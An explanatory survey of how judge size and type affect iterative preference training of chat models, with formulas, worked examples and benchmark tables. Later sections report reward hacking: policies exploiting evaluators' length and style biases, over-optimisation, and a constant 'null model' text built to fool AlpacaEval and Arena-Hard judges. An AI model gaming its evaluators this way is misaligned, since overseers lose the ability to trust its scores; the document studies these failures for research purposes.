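# Reward model size and its effect on iterative preference optimisation of chat models

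## How a preference model trains a chat model over several rounds

Iterative preference optimisation improves a chat model that can already follow instructions. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model compares them, and the first model is trained to make the better answers more likely. The new version then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The method belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of techniques in which people originally compared the answers. A model now usually replaces them because human ratings cost more than most open-source groups can pay, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out.

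The chat model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The judge is the model that labels the policy's answers. The evaluator is a third model, or a group of people, that scores the finished policy on a benchmark.

Judges can be much smaller than the policy they train or several times larger. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a judge of only 0.4 billion. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judges of up to 14 billion parameters for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Whether a bigger judge produces a better chat model depends on how its output is used in training, which differs a good deal between recipes.

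### One round of training

In SPPO, a method from Wu and colleagues, the policy starts as one of two open chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers take about 60,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, discard the answers that come with them, and split the prompts into three portions, one for each round.

In the first round, the policy generates K = 5 answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, using different random seeds so that the answers vary. A small preference model, PairRM, compares the five answers with one another. The policy then trains on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt. The updated policy answers the second portion of prompts in the next round, and training ends after three rounds.

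The preference model's weights stay fixed across all rounds. In each round, the chat model generates new answers, the preference model compares and labels them, and the chat model is then trained on those labels.

The loop also includes a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that the training loss uses to measure how far each answer's probability has moved. Wu and colleagues replace it with the latest policy at the start of every round. Dong and colleagues keep the original instruction-tuned model as the reference for all three rounds, and they train each time on all the labels gathered so far. With a fixed reference, the loss limits the policy's total distance from its starting point. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If the reference is replaced every round, the loss limits only the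 distance moved within that round, so the policy can drift further over several rounds.

Researchers often use the judge to select among trained models as well as to label the training data. Wu and colleagues, for example, chose their training settings by the win rate that the same judge, PairRM, gave the resulting models on held-out prompts. Changing the judge can therefore change both the labels and which model is kept.

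### A few large rounds or new labels at every step

Wu and colleagues train on batches of 64, so they make about 310 updates in one pass over 20,000 prompts before the policy writes new answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers as an adjustable parameter, s. Offline training never refreshes this model (s is infinite), fully online training refreshes it after every update (s = 1), and training in rounds lies between the two.

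They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter judge, and varied s. The score below is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an older GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator. The last part of this section explains the benchmark.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 |
| Offline | 53.2 |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 81.6 |
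| Refresh every 5 updates | 78.7 |
| Refresh every update | 83.1 |

With standard errors between 1.0 and 1.5 points, the difference between offline training and s = 10 is very large, while the difference between s = 10 and s = 1 is small. Fresh answers clearly matter, but the model doesn't need to generate them at every update. Training with a gap of 100 updates was too unstable in this chat setting. This is a little surprising, since others train with longer gaps, and it probably reflects the particular settings used. These results come from one starting model and one judge.

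Raychev and colleagues train the policy fully online. At each step, the policy writes two answers to each of 192 prompts, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards pairs whose two verdicts cancel out. The main runs last about 460 steps.

In a three-round run, the frozen judge labels answers from an already altered policy only twice, at the start of rounds two and three. In an online run it does so hundreds of times, and any mistake the policy can exploit feeds straight back into the next batch. A weakness in a small judge might therefore do little damage in a three-round run but a lot in an online one.

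### Kinds of judge

The oldest design is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. It reads the prompt x and one answer y and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y). The probability that answer y₁ is better than answer y₂ follows from the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

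The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the first wins with probability σ(1), about 0.73. If they score the same, the probability is one half. Dong and colleagues build such a judge by taking a chat model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a number, and training it so that the preferred answer in each labelled pair tends to score higher. Ranking K answers takes K passes through the judge. Because a Bradley-Terry judge always orders answers from best to worst, it cannot represent a cycle in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

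A pairwise preference model reads both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. PairRM computes a relative score for the two answers and passes it through σ. Dong and colleagues trained an ordinary language model to reply "A" or "B", and they divide the probability of "A" by the combined probability of the two letters. Pairwise models can represent circular preferences, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. However, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that their output depends on which answer comes first, and that shuffling the order in the training data reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Comparing every pair among K answers also takes a number of passes that grows with the square of K. The paper's alternative, the general preference model, gives each answer a vector instead of a number, so it can represent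 circular preferences with only K passes.

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. Raychev and colleagues use two versions. The "Answer-Only" judge reads the prompt and two answers and writes A or B. The "Thinking" judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In principle the reasoning can catch errors that an immediate verdict misses, but generating it for every comparison takes more compute. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 such reasonings made the judge modestly more accurate on test pairs, but the researchers used only one per ordering during training to save compute. The Answer-Only judge is similar to the pairwise judge of Dong and colleagues. The main difference is that the Answer-Only judge uses the letter it writes, while the pairwise judge uses the probability of the letter.

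Finally, the policy can grade its own answers. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, Yuan and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter model to judge its own output and then trained it on the resulting pairs. Wu and colleagues compare their results with this approach. Because the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge changes whenever the policy does, and researchers cannot vary its size without varying the policy's.

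| Judge | Reads | Returns | Calls for K answers | Calls for K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | one answer | a number | K | 5 |
| General preference model | one answer | a vector | K | 5 |
| Pairwise | two answers | a probability | K(K − 1), both orders | 20 |
| Generative, verdict only | two answers | A or B | K(K − 1), both orders | 20 |
| Generative, with reasoning | two answers | reasoning, then A or B | K(K − 1), both orders, each with a text to write | 20 |
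| Policy as its own judge | one or two answers | a grade or verdict as text | K or K(K − 1) | 5 or 20 |

Skipping the reversed order halves the number of passes a pairwise judge needs, but the position of the answers may then decide close calls. With only two answers per prompt, as in the online runs of Raychev and colleagues, the quadratic growth in passes doesn't matter, because a Bradley-Terry judge and a pairwise judge that uses both orders each need two passes.

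The type of judge can matter independently of its size. Dong and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry judge and a pairwise judge from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. On RewardBench, a test set for judges, the two scored within two points of each other on ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety, but on reasoning the pairwise judge scored 94.7 and the Bradley-Terry judge 86.4. Dong and colleagues still used the Bradley-Terry judge to train their policy, partly because ranking with it takes less computation and partly because it outputs a plain number, which makes it easier to subtract a length penalty.

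### From labels to an update

The most common training loss is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For one prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected answer it is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ the one it rejected. The policy being trained gives answer y the probability π(y | x), and the frozen reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). The setting β controls how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model. Dong and colleagues set it to 0.1, and Raychev and colleagues set it to 0.02 in most runs.

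When a round starts with the policy identical to the reference, both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −3. The gap between them is 5, which becomes 0.5 when multiplied by β = 0.1, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Log ratios of −5 and −10 would give the same loss, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely than before, provided that the rejected answer's log ratio falls further.

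The SPPO loss treats each answer separately:

L_SPPO = ( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − η · ( P̂(y) − ½ ) )²

π_t is the policy at the start of round t and also the reference. P̂(y) is the judge's estimate of how often answer y beats the policy's answers to the same prompt. It is averaged over all K samples, including y itself, which counts as one half. η scales the target, and Wu and colleagues set it to 1,000. An answer that wins exactly half the time has a target of zero, so the loss does not push its probability up or down. The target is positive for answers that win more often than that and negative for answers that win less often.

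The formula comes from a rule for repeated games that multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to η times its average win rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After taking logarithms, the rescaling becomes a constant that is tedious to estimate, so Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, according to the judge. The experiments run for three rounds, so the proof motivates the method more than it describes what happens in practice.

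*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) examines more than ten variants of DPO and combines the parts that helped. The combined method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.92% to 51.66%, using a reward model to label one fixed dataset, without sampling new responses during training. A performance gap between two published models trained with different reward models may therefore be due as much to the loss and its settings as to the reward model.

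### A worked example

Suppose the policy has written five answers to one prompt and a pairwise judge has compared them all. The probabilities below are invented. Each entry gives the chance that the answer in that row beats the answer in that column.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average win rate | SPPO target (η = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +200 |
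| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 | +90 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −140 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −150 |

For answer 1 the average is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.70, and the target is 1,000 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 200. DPO would take answer 1 as the preferred answer and answer 5 as the rejected one, and ignore the rest. In their experiments Wu and colleagues also trained SPPO on just these two answers, to keep the comparison with DPO fair, so the loss would use the targets +200 and −150. (Strictly, they pick the pair by averaging PairRM's raw scores and not the probabilities, but the choice comes out the same here.)

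No training run gets near a target of +200, which would make the answer e^200 times as likely. While the actual log ratio is small compared with the target, the slope of the squared loss is nearly proportional to the target. The target therefore determines how strongly training pushes an answer's probability up or down. Training pushes answer 1 up strongly and answer 5 down somewhat less strongly.

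A Bradley-Terry judge could not have produced this table. It gives each answer a single score, so the higher-scoring of two answers would do better against every other answer. Here, answer 5 narrowly beats answer 4 but does worse than answer 4 against answers 1 and 2.

Suppose a new judge agrees with the old one on everything except that it gives answer 5 a 0.65 chance of beating answer 4, up from 0.55. The average for answer 4 drops to 0.34 and the average for answer 5 rises to 0.37, so answer 4 replaces answer 5 as the rejected answer in the training data. Both answers are poor, so the policy learns much the same thing from either.

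If the judge ranked the responses the same way but each of its probabilities were half as far from 0.5, DPO would get the same pair and the same loss. The SPPO targets would shrink from +200 and −150 to +100 and −75. SPPO therefore depends on the judge's confidence, which test-set accuracy does not measure.

### What a bigger judge changes

A judge is usually measured by its static accuracy, which is how often it picks the answer labelled better on a fixed test set. Larger judges tend to be more accurate, but how much this helps the policy depends on which comparisons they get better at. A recipe that keeps the best and worst of five answers mostly relies on distinctions that even a mediocre judge can make. An online recipe with two answers per prompt uses whatever pair it gets, including close ones, so a more accurate judge has more room to help. This is inferred from how the recipes work,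 not measured, but it is one reason two careful experiments on judge size could disagree.

Size can also change a judge's biases, but it is hard to tell when it has. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained one policy with their own 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry judge and another with UltraRM-13B, a larger judge from an earlier project. They also measured how strongly each judge's scores rose with answer length.

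| | 8B judge | 13B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of score with answer length | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 65.1 | 55.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 86.4 | 62.4 |
| Resulting policy, length-controlled win rate (%) | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Resulting policy, Arena-Hard score | 29.1 | 24.3 |

The larger judge did worse on every line, but the two judges differed in more than size. UltraRM-13B was built on Llama 2 and the 8B judge on Llama 3, a newer and stronger family. The 8B judge was also trained on a broader mix of data, with more material on safety and reasoning. The comparison is therefore very informative about judge quality but provides almost no evidence about the effect of size. Many comparisons between judges have this defect, because researchers use the judges that are available, and those seldom differ in size alone. Even Raychev and colleagues, who draw all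 their judges from the Qwen3 family and train them on the same labels, caution that parameter count is not fully separate from other differences between the models.

A preference model learns from a fixed collection of answers, but training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in that collection or in a test set. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier run at Anthropic in which the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model averaged more than e^25, roughly 70 billion. Raychev and colleagues trained their preference models on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, then used them to compare stories by a policy that was changing at every step. A preference model can do well on the human-written stories and badly on the policy's. More parameters might help it handle unfamiliar text, but accuracy on a fixed test set cannot show whether they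 do. If they do not, the policy can learn to raise its scores without getting better, which is called over-optimisation.

The least disputed effect of using a larger reward model is that it requires more computation. Computation per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about twenty times as much per word as PairRM. A round with 20,000 prompts and five answers each takes 100,000 passes with a Bradley-Terry reward model, or 400,000 comparisons with a pairwise model that sees both orders, and each comparison processes two answers. The same computation could instead be used for more prompts, more answers per prompt or a larger policy.

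### How researchers score the finished policy

Most of the studies use one or more of three benchmarks, all of which rely on a GPT-4-class model as evaluator.

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions. The policy and a GPT-4 Turbo baseline both answer each one, and a GPT-4 Turbo evaluator gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, and the baseline scores 50% against itself. This measure seems to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be as detailed as possible.

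Their remedy is the length-controlled (LC) win rate. They fit a regression that predicts the evaluator's preference from three terms:

P(policy's answer wins) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The model term measures how good the policy is overall, and the instruction term measures how hard the instruction is for the policy relative to the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, flattened so that very large differences count for little extra. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the LC win rate, which estimates what the score would be if both answers had the same length. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction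 is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's LC win rate moved between 23% and 29% when the instructions asked for different lengths.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. An evaluator such as GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answer with a baseline answer from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the positions swapped, which makes 1,000 judgements per model. The original scoring does not correct for length, so it can disagree with a length-controlled (LC) win rate about which policy is better. When Dong and colleagues penalised long answers in training, their policy's LC win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but its Arena-Hard score fell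 from 29.1 to 22.1.

MT-Bench is the smallest of the three, with 80 two-turn conversations on topics such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 grades each answer directly, without a baseline. MT-Bench is also the least sensitive to differences between models. Li and colleagues found that, among 20 leading models of early 2024, it separated 22.6% of pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval's LC win rate and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

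These three benchmarks are dated by the standards of 2026 because their baselines and evaluators are outdated models, and a high score on them is no longer strong evidence of general ability. In 2025, the 8-billion-parameter online policy of Lanchantin and colleagues scored 83.1% against GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, it scored 62.8%, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size, scored 43.5%. Yet the small policy solved 35.0% of the problems on a mathematics test, down from 47.4% before the training, and the large model solved 67.2%. For their main results, Raychev and colleagues rank their policies with their own 32-billion-parameter evaluator instead of any of the three benchmarks.

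The older benchmarks are still useful for comparing policies that share a starting model, training recipe and evaluator, and differ only in the judge. Comparisons of scores across papers are much less reliable. Dong and colleagues got 31.3% and 37.2% for the same policy on AlpacaEval under two evaluator configurations, and that difference is as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a better judge.

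## Published training runs with small, large and self-supplied judges

Wu and colleagues trained two chat models with three rounds of SPPO, using PairRM, a pairwise judge with 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 rose from 17.1% to 28.53%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 38.77%. The starting scores are the ones Dong and colleagues list. A judge with about a twentieth of the policy's parameters was therefore enough for gains of about 11 and 16 points.

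Both runs used the same judge, prompts and loss, but their final scores differ by ten points. The stronger policy was nearly six points ahead before training and gained more during it.

Little of the improvement seems to depend on SPPO's loss. Snorkel AI had already trained a Mistral model with PairRM and iterative DPO, and Dong and colleagues cite its length-controlled win rate as 26.4%, two points below the SPPO model's.

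A third SPPO model has the highest score. UCLA-AGI's *Gemma-2-9B-It-SPPO-Iter3*, the model card for a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, lists results for each round.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.70 | 40.76 | 1,669 |
| 2 | 50.93 | 44.64 | 1,759 |
| 3 | 53.27 | 47.74 | 1,803 |

The raw win rate rose by 7.0 points between the first and third rounds and the length-controlled rate by 4.6, while answers grew about 8% longer. UCLA-AGI doesn't give the untrained model's score, so it is unclear how much of the 48.70% predates the training. The card doesn't name the judge either, but it was probably PairRM, since the prompts, their split into three portions and the setting η = 1,000 all match the earlier runs.

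### A 34-billion-parameter judge

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a much larger judge, the Bradley-Terry reward model Starling-RM-34B, to train OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model built on Mistral. After three rounds, OpenChat-3.5 reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline.

The 34B judge, Starling-RM-34B, labelled training data only from the second round on. The prompts came from Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has ranked several existing answers to each prompt. In the first round, Liu and colleagues used Nectar's top two answers as the preferred and rejected pair. In later rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt and the judge chose between them.

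| Stage | Source of the labels | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | GPT-4, through Nectar | 29.4 | 30.5 | 2,058 |
| Round 2 | Starling-RM-34B | 42.1 | 41.7 | 1,938 |
| Round 3 | Starling-RM-34B | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 |

Of the 32.8 points gained, 11.7 came before the 34B judge had labelled anything and 21.1 came in the two rounds it labelled.

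Liu and colleagues also used the judge for best-of-n sampling, in which the trained policy writes n answers to a prompt and the judge picks the one to submit. With n = 64, the length-controlled win rate rose from 50.5% to 61.6%. The higher figure reflects both the policy and the judge, so only the 50.5% is comparable with the SPPO results.

The method's other ingredient is a length penalty inside the DPO loss, which applies in rounds two and three:

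L = −log σ( β · m + α · ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

Here m is the gap between the two log ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in tokens (word fragments), and α is 0.02. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the penalty term adds 2 to the sum before training has changed anything, so the loss is already low and its slope is only about a quarter of that in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the slope is about three quarters steeper than in ordinary DPO. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the preferred answer is also the shorter one.

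Without the penalty, answers in round three averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and contained meaningless repetition. That policy had a raw win rate of 57.6% and a length-controlled rate of 45.5%. (The running text of the paper gives the second figure as 12%, which is probably the gap between the two rates.)

The two rounds with the 34B Starling judge added 21 points on AlpacaEval, but results on other benchmarks make it hard to call this a general improvement in the policy. The Arena-Hard score rose from 13.0 to 22.1 after one round of DPO on the Nectar pairs, but was 20.7 after all three rounds. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. The MT-Bench score did improve, from 6.50 to 7.02.

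### An 8-billion-parameter judge

Dong and colleagues did their own instruction tuning, so their Llama-3-8B policy started lower than the others, with a length-controlled win rate of 10.2% before any preference training. Offline DPO raised it to 22.5%, and three rounds with their 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry judge raised it to 31.3%. Over the three rounds, Arena-Hard rose from 5.6 to 29.1 and GSM8K from 74.2% to 80.7%, so this policy, unlike the one trained with Starling, improved on all three benchmarks.

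Dong and colleagues report that the method could also produce a higher-scoring policy, with a length-controlled win rate of 44.84% and an Arena-Hard score of 35.7, but its results on academic tests dropped significantly. They chose the lower-scoring policy after having people compare answers to some randomly chosen prompts, and they warn that small models can overfit these benchmarks. Other groups may have chosen the higher-scoring policy without mentioning it, and readers can't tell which ones did from published scores alone.

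### A 70-billion-parameter policy that judges itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used no separate judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This stage is ordinary supervised training, although the paper counts it as iteration 1. They then ran two rounds of DPO.

In each round, the policy writes four answers to each new prompt and grades them on a five-point scale, writing a short justification before each grade. Because the grades vary between attempts, it grades each answer three times and the researchers take the average. The best and worst answers form a training pair, unless their grades are equal. The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, both small next to SPPO's 20,000 prompts per round.

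| Stage | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings when grading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| After first DPO round | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After second DPO round | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The policy became a slightly better judge as it became a better writer, even though the DPO rounds added no new grading examples. It is harder to tell whether the better grading helped, because the two abilities changed together. Yuan and colleagues give only raw win rates for AlpacaEval, and answers more than doubled in length, so some of the improvement must be suspect, as they acknowledge. They also graded answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written which, and the later models won more often. The gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning.

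Before the policy had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under the researchers' chosen grading instructions and 26.6% under instructions from earlier work. The second figure is below random guessing, probably because equal grades earn no credit. Training on the 1,630 grading examples then raised agreement to 78.7%. All three figures come from 70-billion-parameter models with the same origin, so different instructions and a little training changed a generative judge's accuracy substantially with no change in its size.

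### The runs side by side

Win rates in the table are length-controlled except in the last row.

| Policy | Training loss | Judge | Rounds with that judge | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SPPO | PairRM, 0.4B, pairwise | 3 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SPPO | PairRM, 0.4B, pairwise | 3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SPPO | not named, probably PairRM | 3 | not given | 53.3 |
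| Llama-3-8B with new instruction tuning | DPO | 8B, Bradley-Terry | 3 | 10.2 | 31.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5, 7B | DPO with length penalty | Starling-RM, 34B, Bradley-Terry | 2 of 3 | 17.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | DPO | the policy itself, 70B, generative | 2 | 9.9 (raw) | 20.4 (raw) |

Final win rates do not rise with judge size. The largest judge produced the lowest score, and the smallest probably produced the highest. These results do not mean that small judges are better, because the 70B run started from an older model family and used far less data, while Gemma-2-9B was the newest of the small policies.

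The two rows with separate Bradley-Terry judges look more comparable, and there the 34B judge's policy leads the 8B judge's by 19 points. But when Dong and colleagues added a length penalty of their own, their policy rose to 38.1%, which cuts the lead to 12 points. The lead is under 6 points against the 44.84% policy that they decided not to present. Liu and colleagues also started from a higher win rate and took their first round of labels from GPT-4. Given these differences, the published numbers are compatible with judge size explaining none of the lead or quite a lot of it.

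The runs also differ in their prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the amount of tuning. For example, Liu and colleagues searched over three values of β in each round for plain iterative DPO and reused the best ones. Isolating the judge's effect requires keeping a recipe fixed and relabelling its answers with a different judge.

These runs show that a 0.4B judge can rank an 8B model's answers well enough to be useful, at least for three rounds and at the level of quality these policies had. They do not show whether a larger judge would have improved the same policies further.

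All these scores are from 2024, and the policy that Lanchantin and colleagues trained online in 2025, with a judge of its own size, scores far higher. More recent studies mostly use larger judges than PairRM. The general preference models of Zhang and colleagues (2025) have 2 or 8 billion parameters, and Raychev and colleagues (2026) use generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. The judge in these newer studies is often about as large as the policy or larger, but the best size is still an open question, which is why some researchers vary it.

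### Length, lists and the evaluator's taste

A GPT-4 model scored all the headline results above, so a training judge can raise them either by improving the policy or by giving it traits that GPT-4 scores highly. The best-known such trait is length, since a longer response can score higher without being better.

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because the people in its data also preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues report that once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, developers' models began to exploit this preference far beyond what human readers would have rewarded. Their length correction reordered the March 2024 leaderboard. Three entries built with PairRM each lost between 2.4 and 4.9 points and fell eight places, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long, gained 14.4 points and 20 places. Some of PairRM's contribution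 to a policy's win rate had evidently come from longer answers.

A judge's bias for or against long answers carries over to the policy. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers, one concise and correct, the other wordy and wrong. Policies trained with the models that did well on these pairs gained more, or lost less, when AlpacaEval scores were corrected for length. This is a correlation across existing reward models, so other differences between them may contribute.

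The correction works well when some of a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's and some are shorter, because the regression can then estimate how the evaluator's preference changes with length. It works less well when a policy is always long-winded, because the length term is then nearly the same for every instruction and the regression has little basis for separating a preference for length from a preference for the policy. Dubois and colleagues also shrink the length coefficient slightly, so that when a preference could be due to either, more of it is attributed to the policy. This may partly explain why the unpenalised policy of Liu and colleagues still had a length-controlled win rate of 45.5% despite its repetitive, 5,600-character answers. GPT-4 graded the same policy 6.41 on MT-Bench, below the untrained model's 6.59.

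Limiting the length coefficient is meant to stop a different trick, which keeps the few GPT-4 answers that are much better than the baseline's and similar in length, and cuts all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate is then 3.7%, which is appropriately low. But because the poor answers are exactly the short ones, a regression without the limit attributes their poor quality to length and raises the win rate to 25.9%. With the limit, the win rate is 12.2%, still three times too high.

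Language models used as evaluators tend to favour not only longer answers but also answers with lists and answers in their own style. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate doesn't correct for the last two biases, although the same kind of regression could correct for lists.

### Judges that learned from the evaluator's family

Starling-RM-34B was trained on Nectar, a preference dataset ranked by GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo then scored the finished policy. The judge was therefore a smaller model trained to imitate one close to the evaluator. This is harmless except where GPT-4's preferences are flawed, in which case the policy learns the same mistakes and gets higher benchmark scores for them. SPPO's rounds use no answers or labels directly from GPT-4, so the link between training and evaluation is weaker.

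This link could especially distort comparisons between judges of different sizes. A larger judge can probably imitate GPT-4's rankings more closely, including the arbitrary parts, and a policy trained with it would then earn a higher win rate from GPT-4 without being any more useful to people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is only a proxy for human judgement in their results. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about using language models both to train a policy and to score it, even when the two models are different.

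Dubois and colleagues scored the same models with three evaluators, so their results show how much the choice of evaluator matters. The figures are win rates in per cent against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline.

| Evaluator | Score of Claude 3 Opus | Score of Mistral Large | Score of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Score of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
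| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

The order of the four models is the same in every row, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. But the sizes of the gaps depend on the evaluator. Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 2 points according to one evaluator and by 15 according to another. These models also differ quite a lot in strength. Two policies that differ only in the judge used to train them are usually much closer together, and a change of evaluator might well reverse their order.

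### A constant answer with a high win rate

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) give the most extreme demonstration that these scores can diverge from quality. They submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction. They designed the text to confuse the evaluator, without using the benchmarks' own instructions.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model before October 2024 |
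|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction made things worse here, because the text was short and the regression gave it credit for brevity.

The training runs above still have value. Zheng and colleagues also tested simpler constant texts that contained only self-praise or a request for a high grade, and these had win rates below 1% with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Fooling the evaluator required a deliberately constructed text, and nothing suggests that SPPO or the other recipes produced anything similar by accident. A policy in ordinary training is not trained on the evaluator's verdicts, so it can learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses only to the extent that its training judge shares them or researchers select models by benchmark score.

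The milder biases are the ones that matter when comparing judges of different sizes. If two judges are used to train the same policy with the same recipe, and both favour long, list-filled answers equally, the evaluator's bias toward such answers inflates both win rates by about the same amount and barely affects the comparison. It does affect the comparison if one judge is more biased than the other, and *RM-Bench* indicates that judges do differ in this. A fair comparison therefore needs answer lengths alongside the win rates, and preferably a test with right and wrong answers, such as GSM8K, which revealed the harm done by the two Starling rounds.

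## A direct comparison of 2B and 8B judges in self-play training

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang and colleagues trained the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eight times, once for each combination of judge size (2 or 8 billion parameters), judge type (Bradley-Terry or general preference model, GPM) and training loss (SPPO or their own variant, general preference optimisation, GPO). Both losses are self-play methods, because they compare each answer with others from the same policy. Each run lasted three rounds, so the experiment produced 24 policies.

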